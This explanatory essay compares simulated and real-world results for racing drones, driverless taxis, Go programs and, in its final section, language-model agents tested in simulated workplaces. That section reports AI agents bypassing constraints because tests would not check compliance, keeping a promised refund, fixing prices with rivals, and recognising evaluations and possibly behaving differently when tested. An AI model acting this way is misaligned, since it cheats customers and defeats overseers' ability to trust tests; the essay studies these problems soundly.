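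The simulated drone always knew its exact position, which a real drone never does. To allow for this, training used gates much smaller than the real ones. The real openings were 1.5 metres wide, but the most cautious networks trained with openings of 0.4 metres. A network that keeps the drone's centre within 20 centimetres of the middle of a real gate leaves at least 55 centimetres on each side for the drone's own width and for errors.

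The network had no training on the real drone, but the rest of the system needed real data. The camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle often changed after a crash or repair. An error of 1 degree shifts the estimated position by about 17 centimetres when the gate is 10 metres away. After a repair, the team flew the course with one of its safer networks, then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the gates predicted from the map lined up with those in the recorded pictures.

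Each race was two laps through 11 gates. The team trained several networks and named each after its fastest real run, so M16 took between 16 and 17 seconds. These are the official results of MonoRace's three races against former world champions:

| Round | Network | MonoRace | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | M17 | 17.18 s | Vicent, no finishing time |
| Semi-final | M16 | 16.59 s | Killian, no finishing time |
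| Final | M16 | No finishing time | Yuki, no finishing time |

MonoRace's fastest run was in the semi-final, at 16.56 seconds by the drone's own timing. The fastest human time in the last two rounds was 19.14 seconds, so MonoRace was clearly faster over a completed race. But none of its three opponents has a finishing time from their race against it, and MonoRace has none from the final, so its tournament win depended partly on staying in the air.

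### Finishing times transferred better than crash rates

Bahnam and colleagues also flew each network 100 times in simulation, varying every parameter of the drone by up to 30%. The real finishing times closely matched the simulated averages. The simulated crash rates predicted the real ones less well, because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's estimate of its position.

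| Network | Fastest real run | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 16.56 s | 94% | Finished 1 of 2 knockout races |
| M17 | 17–18 s | About 90% | 5 of 7 flights |
| M23 | 23–24 s | About 90% | 38 of 43 flights |

M23 was the most reliable network, with a real success rate of 88.4% (95% confidence interval about 76% to 95%). Its apparent close agreement with the simulator is partly a coincidence, because the simulated crashes happened when a network could not control a drone with unusual physical properties, while most of M23's real failures were development or hardware problems.

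For M17, the difference between a 90% success rate and five successes in seven flights could easily be luck. If its true success rate were 90%, it would still fail at least twice in seven flights about 15% of the time. The causes of the crashes are better evidence than the rates. M17 crashed both times because vibration and hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, which made the drone's estimate of its own movement badly wrong. This fault could not occur in a simulator that gave the network the drone's exact position.

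The team fixed this by comparing each accelerometer reading with the acceleration predicted by the simulator's model of the drone. When the two differed too much, the software used the prediction instead. M17 had crashed in two of four flights before the change and finished all three afterwards. Seven flights are too few to prove that the fix worked, since both crashes would fall in the first four flights 29% of the time by chance. But the team also replayed the data from a crashed flight with the new software, and the estimated path correctly led into the gate that the drone had hit.

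Electrical interference also corrupted from 8% to 75% of the camera's pictures per flight in ten recorded real flights. MonoRace completed the course with half its pictures corrupted. In the flight with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture and got through one gate before hitting the next. Another flight ended when the camera failed completely.

Finishing times should transfer better than crash rates because they depend mainly on thrust and drag, which the engineers had measured, and because small errors in one turn can cancel out in the next. The network also corrects its course as it flies. During M16's fastest run, the measured forces differed substantially from the simulator's standard model and sometimes fell outside the 30% range, but the drone still finished. A crash, by contrast, can result from a single momentary error. Finishing times also exclude every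 run that ended in a crash, and those are the runs that differed most from the simulation.

Finishing times also don't measure damage to the drone. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) found in *SkyDreamer* that policies trained for another racing system tended to switch the motors between full power and almost none. This can be the best strategy in simulation, but it overheats real motors and can burn them out. The researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes during training. A simulator that doesn't model motor heat would not show this problem, even if it predicted finishing times accurately.

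### The trade between speed and reliability

Bahnam and colleagues found a clear trade-off between speed and robustness. The differences came partly from the reward. M23 earned no extra reward for approaching a gate faster than 10 metres a second, while M17's limit was too high to matter in practice.

The range of drones simulated in training also mattered. A propeller's thrust is roughly proportional to a thrust coefficient times the square of the motor's speed. In M23's training, the coefficient could be 50% below normal and the top motor speed 40% below, so the weakest possible drone had only 0.5 × 0.6² = 18% of the normal maximum thrust. The figure was about 27% for M17 and 61% for M16. M23 therefore had to prepare for drones that could barely turn, and could not learn to rely on strong motors as M16 could.

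M16 succeeded in 94% of its simulated flights, so those results gave no reason to choose a slower network. On the real drone, fast turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit, and fast flight also blurs camera images, so the position errors missing from the simulator probably increased with speed. A simulator that leaves out such errors will tend to make fast policies look safer than they are.

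Even M23's record would not be good enough for much longer flights. Each run has 22 gates, so an 88.4% success rate corresponds to about one failure per 180 gates. If failures are equally likely at every gate, the drone would complete a course ten times as long only 29% of the time, though its average lap time would be the same.

### A best lap is not a reliable finish

M17 won the competition's main event for autonomous drones, which gave each team 15 minutes and counted only its fastest time. Under that rule, crashes matter little as long as one run succeeds.

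Suppose a drone finishes 70% of its runs and beats its opponent whenever it finishes, while the opponent never crashes. With five attempts, the drone has a 99.8% chance of setting the faster time. It would win a single race 70% of the time and a best-of-nine match about 90% of the time. But a delivery company would need something closer to ten finished runs in a row, and the drone has only a 3% chance of that.

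Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* reports on the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026. A drone from TII Racing, the team behind the tests in two halls, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832. The human pilot Minchan Kim then beat TII's drone in a best-of-nine final.

Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew clean, controlled lines while he waited for it to crash. The score was 4–4 after eight races, and in the last race the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. The match shows that a drone could set the fastest autonomous lap of the event and still lose to a patient human, but it does not establish that Kim was the better racer, because two equally good opponents would be level after eight races about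 27% of the time.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told Dajani that the main difference was Kim's ability to recover after a crash. For Swift and MonoRace, training may partly explain this difference. In both simulators, an episode ended as soon as the drone hit a gate, so neither policy practised flying on afterwards. TII's earlier drone used a different method, so its loss in 2026 may be weak evidence about policies trained in simulation.

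Other drones on the course cause further problems. Al Shehhi said that disturbances from a nearby drone can affect the sensors and make her team's drone lose control. The team trains for disturbances, but she said that sometimes "you only discover the problems after the flight". In a race between four autonomous drones at the same event, only one completed the course. In 2025, MonoRace flew into another team's drone because it had no way of detecting the other drone.

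### Choosing teams by their simulated results

The AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest for autonomous drones, used simulation to select teams for its physical qualifier. About 3,000 teams entered. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that two virtual rounds reduced the field to 15 teams, which then flew identical real drones in California. The teams did not know exactly where the gates would be.

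A team from Kazakhstan flew its drone at full speed and crashed into the first gate. A Czech team called Remānguys flew so cautiously that its members compared the drone to a robot vacuum cleaner. The drone searched for one gate at a time, and the team came ninth, qualifying for the final along with nine other teams. According to Georgia Tech's *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*, the university's team came seventh in the virtual rounds before it had tested its algorithms on physical drones.

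The simulated rounds may have been a sensible way to remove weak entries, since nobody could have flown 3,000 teams' software on real drones. They provide much less evidence about the order of the best 15 teams. To check this, the organizers could compare the virtual and real rankings and fly a few teams that narrowly missed the cut.

### Racing games and real cars

The gap between simulated and real performance seems much larger in car racing. Sony AI's program Gran Turismo Sophy beat champion players of the video game Gran Turismo, a result published in 2022. In September 2026, real autonomous race cars were still seconds slower than professional drivers.

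These are different systems, so the contrast does not measure how much performance a policy loses when it moves from a simulator to the real world. Sophy trained and competed in the same game, whereas an agent driving a real car has to estimate the car's position and adjust to changes in grip as the tyres heat up and wear. Crashing a car also costs far more than breaking a drone, so a team has good reason to drive more slowly than it could.

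To measure transfer, researchers would need a policy and a professional driver to each drive both a real car and its simulated copy. If the policy won by two seconds in simulation and lost by three on the track, its advantage would have fallen by five seconds. Comparing the driver's times in both settings would help researchers estimate how much of that drop came from the simulator's errors and how much from the policy's reliance on them.

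## What simulation can establish about safety

A racing team can measure how often its drone crashes by flying it and letting it crash, but a driverless taxi company can't take that risk with passengers on board, so it relies more heavily on simulation. The company can use simulation to find failures or to show that failures are rare, but showing that they are rare requires a far better simulator.

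### Finding failures and showing that they are rare

A failure in simulation gives engineers something to test on real hardware. Suppose a simulated taxi hits a cyclist who rides out from behind a parked van. Engineers can recreate the situation on a closed track with a dummy. If the real taxi also hits the dummy, they have found a real fault, however crude the simulator was. If it stops in time, they have lost only a few hours.

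Some leads come from scoring mistakes. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed runs by robot-control programs, which found that in about a quarter of them the scoring required something the instructions had left out or contradicted.

A simulated pass is good evidence of safety only if the simulator contains the hazard, reproduces it accurately enough to cause the failure, and scores the result as a failure. Suppose a taxi completes a million simulated trips without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate in the simulator is probably at most 3 per million trips. But if the simulator has no flooded roads, while real taxis encounter one on 1 trip in 20,000 and drive into half of them, the real failure rate is at least 25 per million. Running more trips in the same simulator would not reveal these failures.

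Engineers sometimes leave hazards out of a simulation on purpose to test one part of the software. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator whose developers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. They gave the module the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. In about 6,000 runs, it crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate they cite. This result is a good reason to look for faults in the planner, but it does not predict the real crash rate, because the test excludes every crash in which the car fails to detect something.

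### From a simulated pedestrian to a dummy on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a real car to repeat both tests that had failed in simulation and tests that had passed. The car was a Lincoln sedan running version 3.5 of Apollo, an open-source driving system. They scanned part of a test ground in Concord, California, and built a detailed simulated copy of it.

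They described the test in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a range of situations and how likely each one is. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and walked on. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres before hesitating, and hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds. The safety rule required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian at all times. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the rule allowed the bumper to come within about 0.4 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

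A second program, VerifAI, drew values from these ranges, ran 1,294 cases in the simulator and recorded how close the car came to breaking the rule in each. The car broke it in about 2% of cases. The researchers chose seven cases to test on the track and ran each two to five times, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
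|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, with settings close to those of failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with settings far from those of failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs of cases that were safe in simulation (14 of 15) were also safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, crept forward repeatedly while the dummy stood still, and then hit it.

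The sample is very small. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to nearly 100% for the second. Even so, if the simulated and real results were unrelated, the chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would be among those eight would be below 1%. The simulator was useful for deciding what to test on the track.

The simulated passes are less reassuring. One case that passed in simulation failed on the track. Its minimum distance in simulation was 5.85 metres, larger than that of one of the cases chosen as far from failure, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. Passes also outnumbered failures by about 49 to 1 among the 1,294 simulated cases. If 62.5% of the roughly 26 simulated failures are real, the simulator found about 16 real failures. If 1.3% of the passes would fail on the track, it missed about as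 many, and 15 track runs are too few to rule out that rate.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning. In most of these, the car kept switching between yielding and going first. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened because the software did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A test with perfect object positions, like the one in *TeraSim*, could not have produced this perception failure.

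Some of the mismatch arose because a person at the track had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, the researchers took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. The worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths still averaged between 5 and 11, where 1 means an error of one metre or one second. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed by about 1 to 4. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

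### Fatal crashes replayed with a different driver

The fullest comparison between simulated safety and later experience comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts with every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports and other records. The researchers, all Waymo employees, then replaced one human driver at a time with the company's software and simulated what would have happened.

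After exclusions, 72 crashes remained, with 91 drivers for the software to replace. Of these drivers, 52 were initiators, who had made the first unexpected move, and 39 were responders, who had to react to it. The software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the initiator, without an emergency manoeuvre. When it replaced the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and made four less severe. The other three ended as before, with another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind.

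The perfect score for initiators is weak evidence of unusual skill. The human initiators had done things such as running a red light, drifting out of their lane or turning across oncoming traffic, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids most of these crashes. Because every crash in the sample began with a human error, the sample could hardly reveal errors that only a computer would make. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated car may fail in different ways from a person.

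The responder cases are a harder test, and some of the researchers' choices made them even harder. The other driver never took evasive action, and the researchers ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result. Other choices may have helped the software. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, and most of the surrounding traffic was missing. All the roads had speed limits of 45 miles an hour or less, and every crash with a recorded road condition happened on a dry surface.

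### The record on real roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

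The last row means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo assumed that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raised the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the correction explains little of the result. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It covers only ordinary streets in places with little snow, and it does not adjust for the time of day. The mileage also combines many versions of the software. The figures therefore compare Waymo's fleet with the average driver in five areas, and they do not support claims about expert drivers or other conditions.

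The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police (*Rise of the machines*, 2026). These judgements are subjective, but they don't depend on Waymo's estimate of unreported crashes.

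The result is based on 64 driverless crashes and varies by city. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo supplied the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs in full, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for them.

### Which forecasts can be compared with outcomes

The road record can't yet confirm or refute what the simulations forecast about deaths. Waymo does not report a separate death rate because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The simulations also started from situations that were already going wrong and estimated how often the software would get the car out safely. A crash rate also depends on how often such situations arise around a Waymo car.

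Simulated and real-world results are easier to compare by type of crash. In simulation, the software never ran into the back of another vehicle, but it did no better than people at avoiding being hit from behind. On real roads, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. In both settings, the software's advantage over people was larger for hitting the vehicle ahead than for being hit from behind, although the real cars did better at avoiding being hit than the three simulated cases suggested. One possible reason is that each simulation began with the other driver already on course to hit the Waymo car. A car that brakes early and gently may get into fewer such situations, and the simulations could not measure that.

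In simulation, the software avoided all 16 pedestrian crashes. On real roads, its cars had 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 93. In January 2026, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. The simulations correctly predicted that such crashes would become much rarer, but avoiding all 16 did not mean the software would never hit a pedestrian.

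This agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the simulator. The simulations covered fatal crashes, while the road data mostly cover less serious ones, and Waymo has changed its software since 2021. A traffic engineer without a simulator might have guessed that a careful car would rarely hit others but would still get hit from behind. Waymo also tested its cars on public roads with trained drivers on board before removing the drivers, so the good record is evidence for the whole process and not for simulation alone.

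### Faults that appeared on the road

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. When NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

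Schools in Austin recorded 19 incidents, according to The Robot Report. In one, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo responded with a software update, and its recall covered 3,067 vehicles. But five of the Austin incidents happened after the company had assured the school district that updates would solve the problem. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, looked into further incidents in January 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November whether the update had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur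 Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Later changes may have worked, although the period includes the summer holidays.

A simulator with perfectly realistic school buses could still miss this fault. The cars often slowed down or stopped, so a test that ended once the car was stationary would have recorded a success. Crash statistics would miss it too, because illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash.

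Two recalls of Waymo cars in 2026 involved conditions outside the fatal-crash study, which covered dry roads with moderate speed limits. On faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA also describes a fault that could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo limited where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy. Like the runtime limits on the X-62A, such restrictions can reduce the danger before engineers correct the driving software.

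Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but that so many had requested confirmation at once that replies were slow and some cars held up traffic. It paused the service, and later announced an update to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The cars would probably have passed a simulation of one car at one unlit signal, because the delay arose only when many cars needed help at once.

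### Superhuman play and the worst case

A car can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault, because the crash rate is an average that depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose a game-playing program always loses from one kind of position, which ordinary opponents create in 1 game in 100,000. Its record against them will look perfect, but an opponent who can create that position on purpose will beat it almost every time.

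The Go program KataGo had a superhuman record against ordinary opponents, but that record put no limit on how badly it could do against an opponent trained to beat it.

Defending against the attack has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first added hand-made examples of the dangerous positions to KataGo's training. The second trained the program against a series of attackers, with a new attacker after each round of improvement. The third used a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against an attacker newly trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original trick of surrounding a ring of stones, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of the trick without fully learning to handle it in general.

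The same can happen when engineers fix a driving fault and then test the new software on the incidents that revealed it. A better test would also include new variations of those incidents, preferably from people who did not write the fix and are trying to make the car fail.

Few people on the road try to make a driverless car crash, whereas a Go program's opponent is trying to beat it, so average performance matters more on the road than in Go. An 82% reduction in injury crashes is a large benefit even if a rare fault remains. But the risk from such a fault falls mainly on the people who encounter it, such as children at a bus stop, and an average over 271 million miles contains little information about the risk to them.

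### What regulators ask of a simulator

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers use simulated tests as evidence for approval if they show that the simulation tools are credible. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving take the same approach. Under both, credibility depends on what the tools can do, how closely they reproduce measured data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle and the conditions it will drive in.

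A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence of safety has to document its models and the data behind them, check the code, compare simulated results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. How accurate the simulation must be depends on its purpose. In the experiment by Fremont and colleagues, only 8 of the 23 track runs had a minimum distance between car and pedestrian within a metre of the simulated value. That is far too inaccurate for certifying how much room the car leaves a pedestrian, but it was good enough for choosing track tests, because the scenarios that failed in simulation produced most of the failures on the track.

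Under the UN approach, simulation covers a wide range of situations, and track tests check some of them with the real car. Tests on public roads then expose the car to unscripted traffic. Assessors also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer reports problems after the car enters service.

These later steps matter because a credibility assessment doesn't reveal which hazards the simulation leaves out. Comparing simulated and real braking on wet asphalt can show that the simulator models wet asphalt accurately, but not that it lacks a flooded road. Reports from cars in service can reveal the omission, but only after real cars have met the hazard. The United States relies especially on such reports because it has no general system of government approval for driving software before deployment. NHTSA usually acts after a fault appears, as it did with the school buses.

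### The case for relying on simulation

Defenders of simulation reply that relying on real-world testing would be worse. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) argues that testing every change of environment and every unusual situation on real roads would be far too expensive and dangerous, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) likewise calls exhaustive real-world testing costly, impractical and dangerous. No ethics board would let a company test its cars by having children run in front of them. Waiting for such situations to arise by chance is hardly better, because each new software version would then first be tested in a real emergency.

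Track tests with dummies avoid the ethical problem but take a lot of staff time. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and another half-day for around 25 runs. At that rate, running all 1,294 of their cases once would take about 26 working days, and those cases cover only one pedestrian at one intersection. A company with thousands of scenarios and frequent software updates could not repeat them all on a track.

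Waymo cites a RAND modelling study in which waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars led to more harm than accepting ones slightly safer than people, because human drivers went on crashing in the meantime. This is a serious argument against demanding proof that a car will never fail, but it applies only if the car is safer than people. Passing a simulated test can't establish that without evidence that the simulator is accurate.

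Developers can't do without simulation, as its defenders say, but the difficulty of real tests doesn't make simulated ones more accurate. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that replaying human crashes is not enough by itself to show that a car is ready. Li and colleagues note that developers rarely measure whether a system that passes a test in simulation also passes it in the real world.

Developers could measure how often simulated passes are wrong by repeating a random sample of them on a track, along with the simulated failures. For the hesitating pedestrian, if they repeated about 230 different passes without a real failure, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.3% of passes were wrong. The simulator would then probably have found more real failures than it missed. At 25 runs per half-day, the test would take about five working days after the initial setup.

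## Language-model agents tested in simulated workplaces

A company that wants an AI agent to answer customers, issue refunds and order stock can test it in a simulated workplace first, because the agent's early mistakes, like a driverless taxi's, would affect real people. A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind chatbots, that can also use software. It reads text or pictures of a screen, writes out its reasoning, and calls a tool such as a search engine or a refund form. The tool's output becomes part of the agent's next input, and the loop repeats, sometimes for thousands of steps.

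### What a simulated workplace contains

The simplest part of a simulated workplace is mock software, such as a copy of an airline's booking system filled with invented passengers. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the right bookings have changed. Many tests also need customers or colleagues, and a second language model usually plays them from a written brief. The brief might describe someone who wants to return a lamp but has lost the receipt.

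Safety tests add a situation in which misconduct would help the agent finish its task. For example, the agent may have to complete a report by evening, and the only way to get the missing figures is to use a colleague's password without permission. In some tests, another model generates the details during the test and plays everyone the agent meets.

### Which causes of the gap carry over

A simulated workplace can reproduce some office tasks almost perfectly, because it doesn't have to model contact, friction or air and can run the same spreadsheet program as an office. Delays matter a little, because mock tools usually respond at once, while real websites time out or require a code sent to somebody's phone.

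Other causes apply almost unchanged to language-model agents. Some driving policies learned from the positions of cars that no camera could see, and a simulated customer may likewise volunteer an order number that a real one would have to look for. Agents also learn to exploit scoring errors, a behaviour developers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, late in the training of five Claude models, an automated classifier flagged 2.0% to 2.7% of episodes because the model had recognized a constraint and then justified bypassing it. In 42% of the flagged episodes for one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, the justification was that the tests would not check whether the model had complied.

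A language model can work out that somebody is testing it, and may then change what it does. This is a largely new reason for an agent to behave differently in simulation and in the real world. A drone's policy may react to differences between simulated and real images, but it can't work out that it is in a test.

### A simulated vending business and real shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has worked with both simulated and real shops. Its paper *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week. The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

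Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In another run, the model treated the business as closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. The model did not take a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

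Many of these losses came from conversations with customers, which the simulator did not include. It used a formula to calculate how much customers bought at a given price, so the agent never faced requests for discounts or appeals to sympathy. The simulated score therefore provided almost no evidence about whether the agent could refuse a persuasive customer. The simulated and real profits also cannot be compared directly, because the shops had different goods, costs and customers.

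In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop largely stopped having weeks in which it sold at a loss. It used newer models, but it also had better tools for tracking costs and a procedure that required checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. Staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas, including a contract to buy onions at a later date for a price fixed in advance, which US law has banned since 1958. When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give goods away, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

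Andon Labs also built a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025. It covers a year and includes suppliers who overcharge and customers who demand refunds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the second phase of the real shop, ended the simulated year with about $3,800 on average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and that it had agreed prices with rival shops in a version with several competitors. The score counts only money, so it rewards such behaviour as long as nobody in the simulation punishes it, and the agent with the highest balance might be the one most likely to get a real shop owner sued.

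Paired trials would give a better comparison. Andon Labs could load a real shop's stock, costs and customer messages into the simulator, run the same model there, and compare its decisions with those it made in the shop. This would work well for single decisions but less well for whole months, because a different answer to a customer changes what customers ask for later.

### Simulated customers are easier than real ones

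*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of simulated and real customers. It is based on τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases.

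The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the most favourable of the 31 simulators. A typical simulator would overestimate the agent's success rate by less, but most of the general-purpose models did overestimate it.

Differences between how real and simulated customers converse may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once, and to change their approach without comment when the agent made a mistake, whereas a real customer might complain. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and more likely to ask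 questions.

More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into a score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models trained to imitate users or people did worse than most of the general models. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, but the researchers think this was because the four models were bad at following their briefs. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

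The scoring was also unreliable. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, people judged 71% to be successes. Of those that passed, people judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. People are not always the better judges, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. A company that cares about both its rules and its customers would therefore need both measures.

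These people were paid to play customers, and most were English speakers in the United States. Someone who has lost $400 on a cancelled flight may be harder to deal with than someone pretending to. If so, even 63.6% is too high an estimate for a real airline.

### When an agent suspects a test

Developers have known for some time that language models can recognise when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. The clues can be as simple as an email address no company would use, or a colleague whose messages read as if a language model wrote them.

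Models have become more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

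The system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's technical report on the model, uses a different measure. An automated investigator examines the model's internal activity as well as its words, and a judge scores each test from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's tests reached this score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. This 43% is compatible with the 96% because a model can mention that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility.

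cheema's main complaint is that the system card barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. The 43% would be alarming if the model had avoided misconduct only because it suspected a test, but much less so if the influenced choice was to point out that a document looked fake.

A high rate of suspicion isn't enough to make a test misleading. The rate also has to differ between tests and real work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but in only 5% of real tasks, its rate of misconduct is

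0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.18% in tests, and

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9% in real work.

The tests would then underestimate misconduct by a factor of about 11. If the model were equally suspicious in real work, the two rates would be the same. A developer therefore needs to measure suspicion in real use as well as in tests.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests, which is the opposite of the worry that models behave better when they think somebody is watching.

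Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation substantially improved them, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real work.

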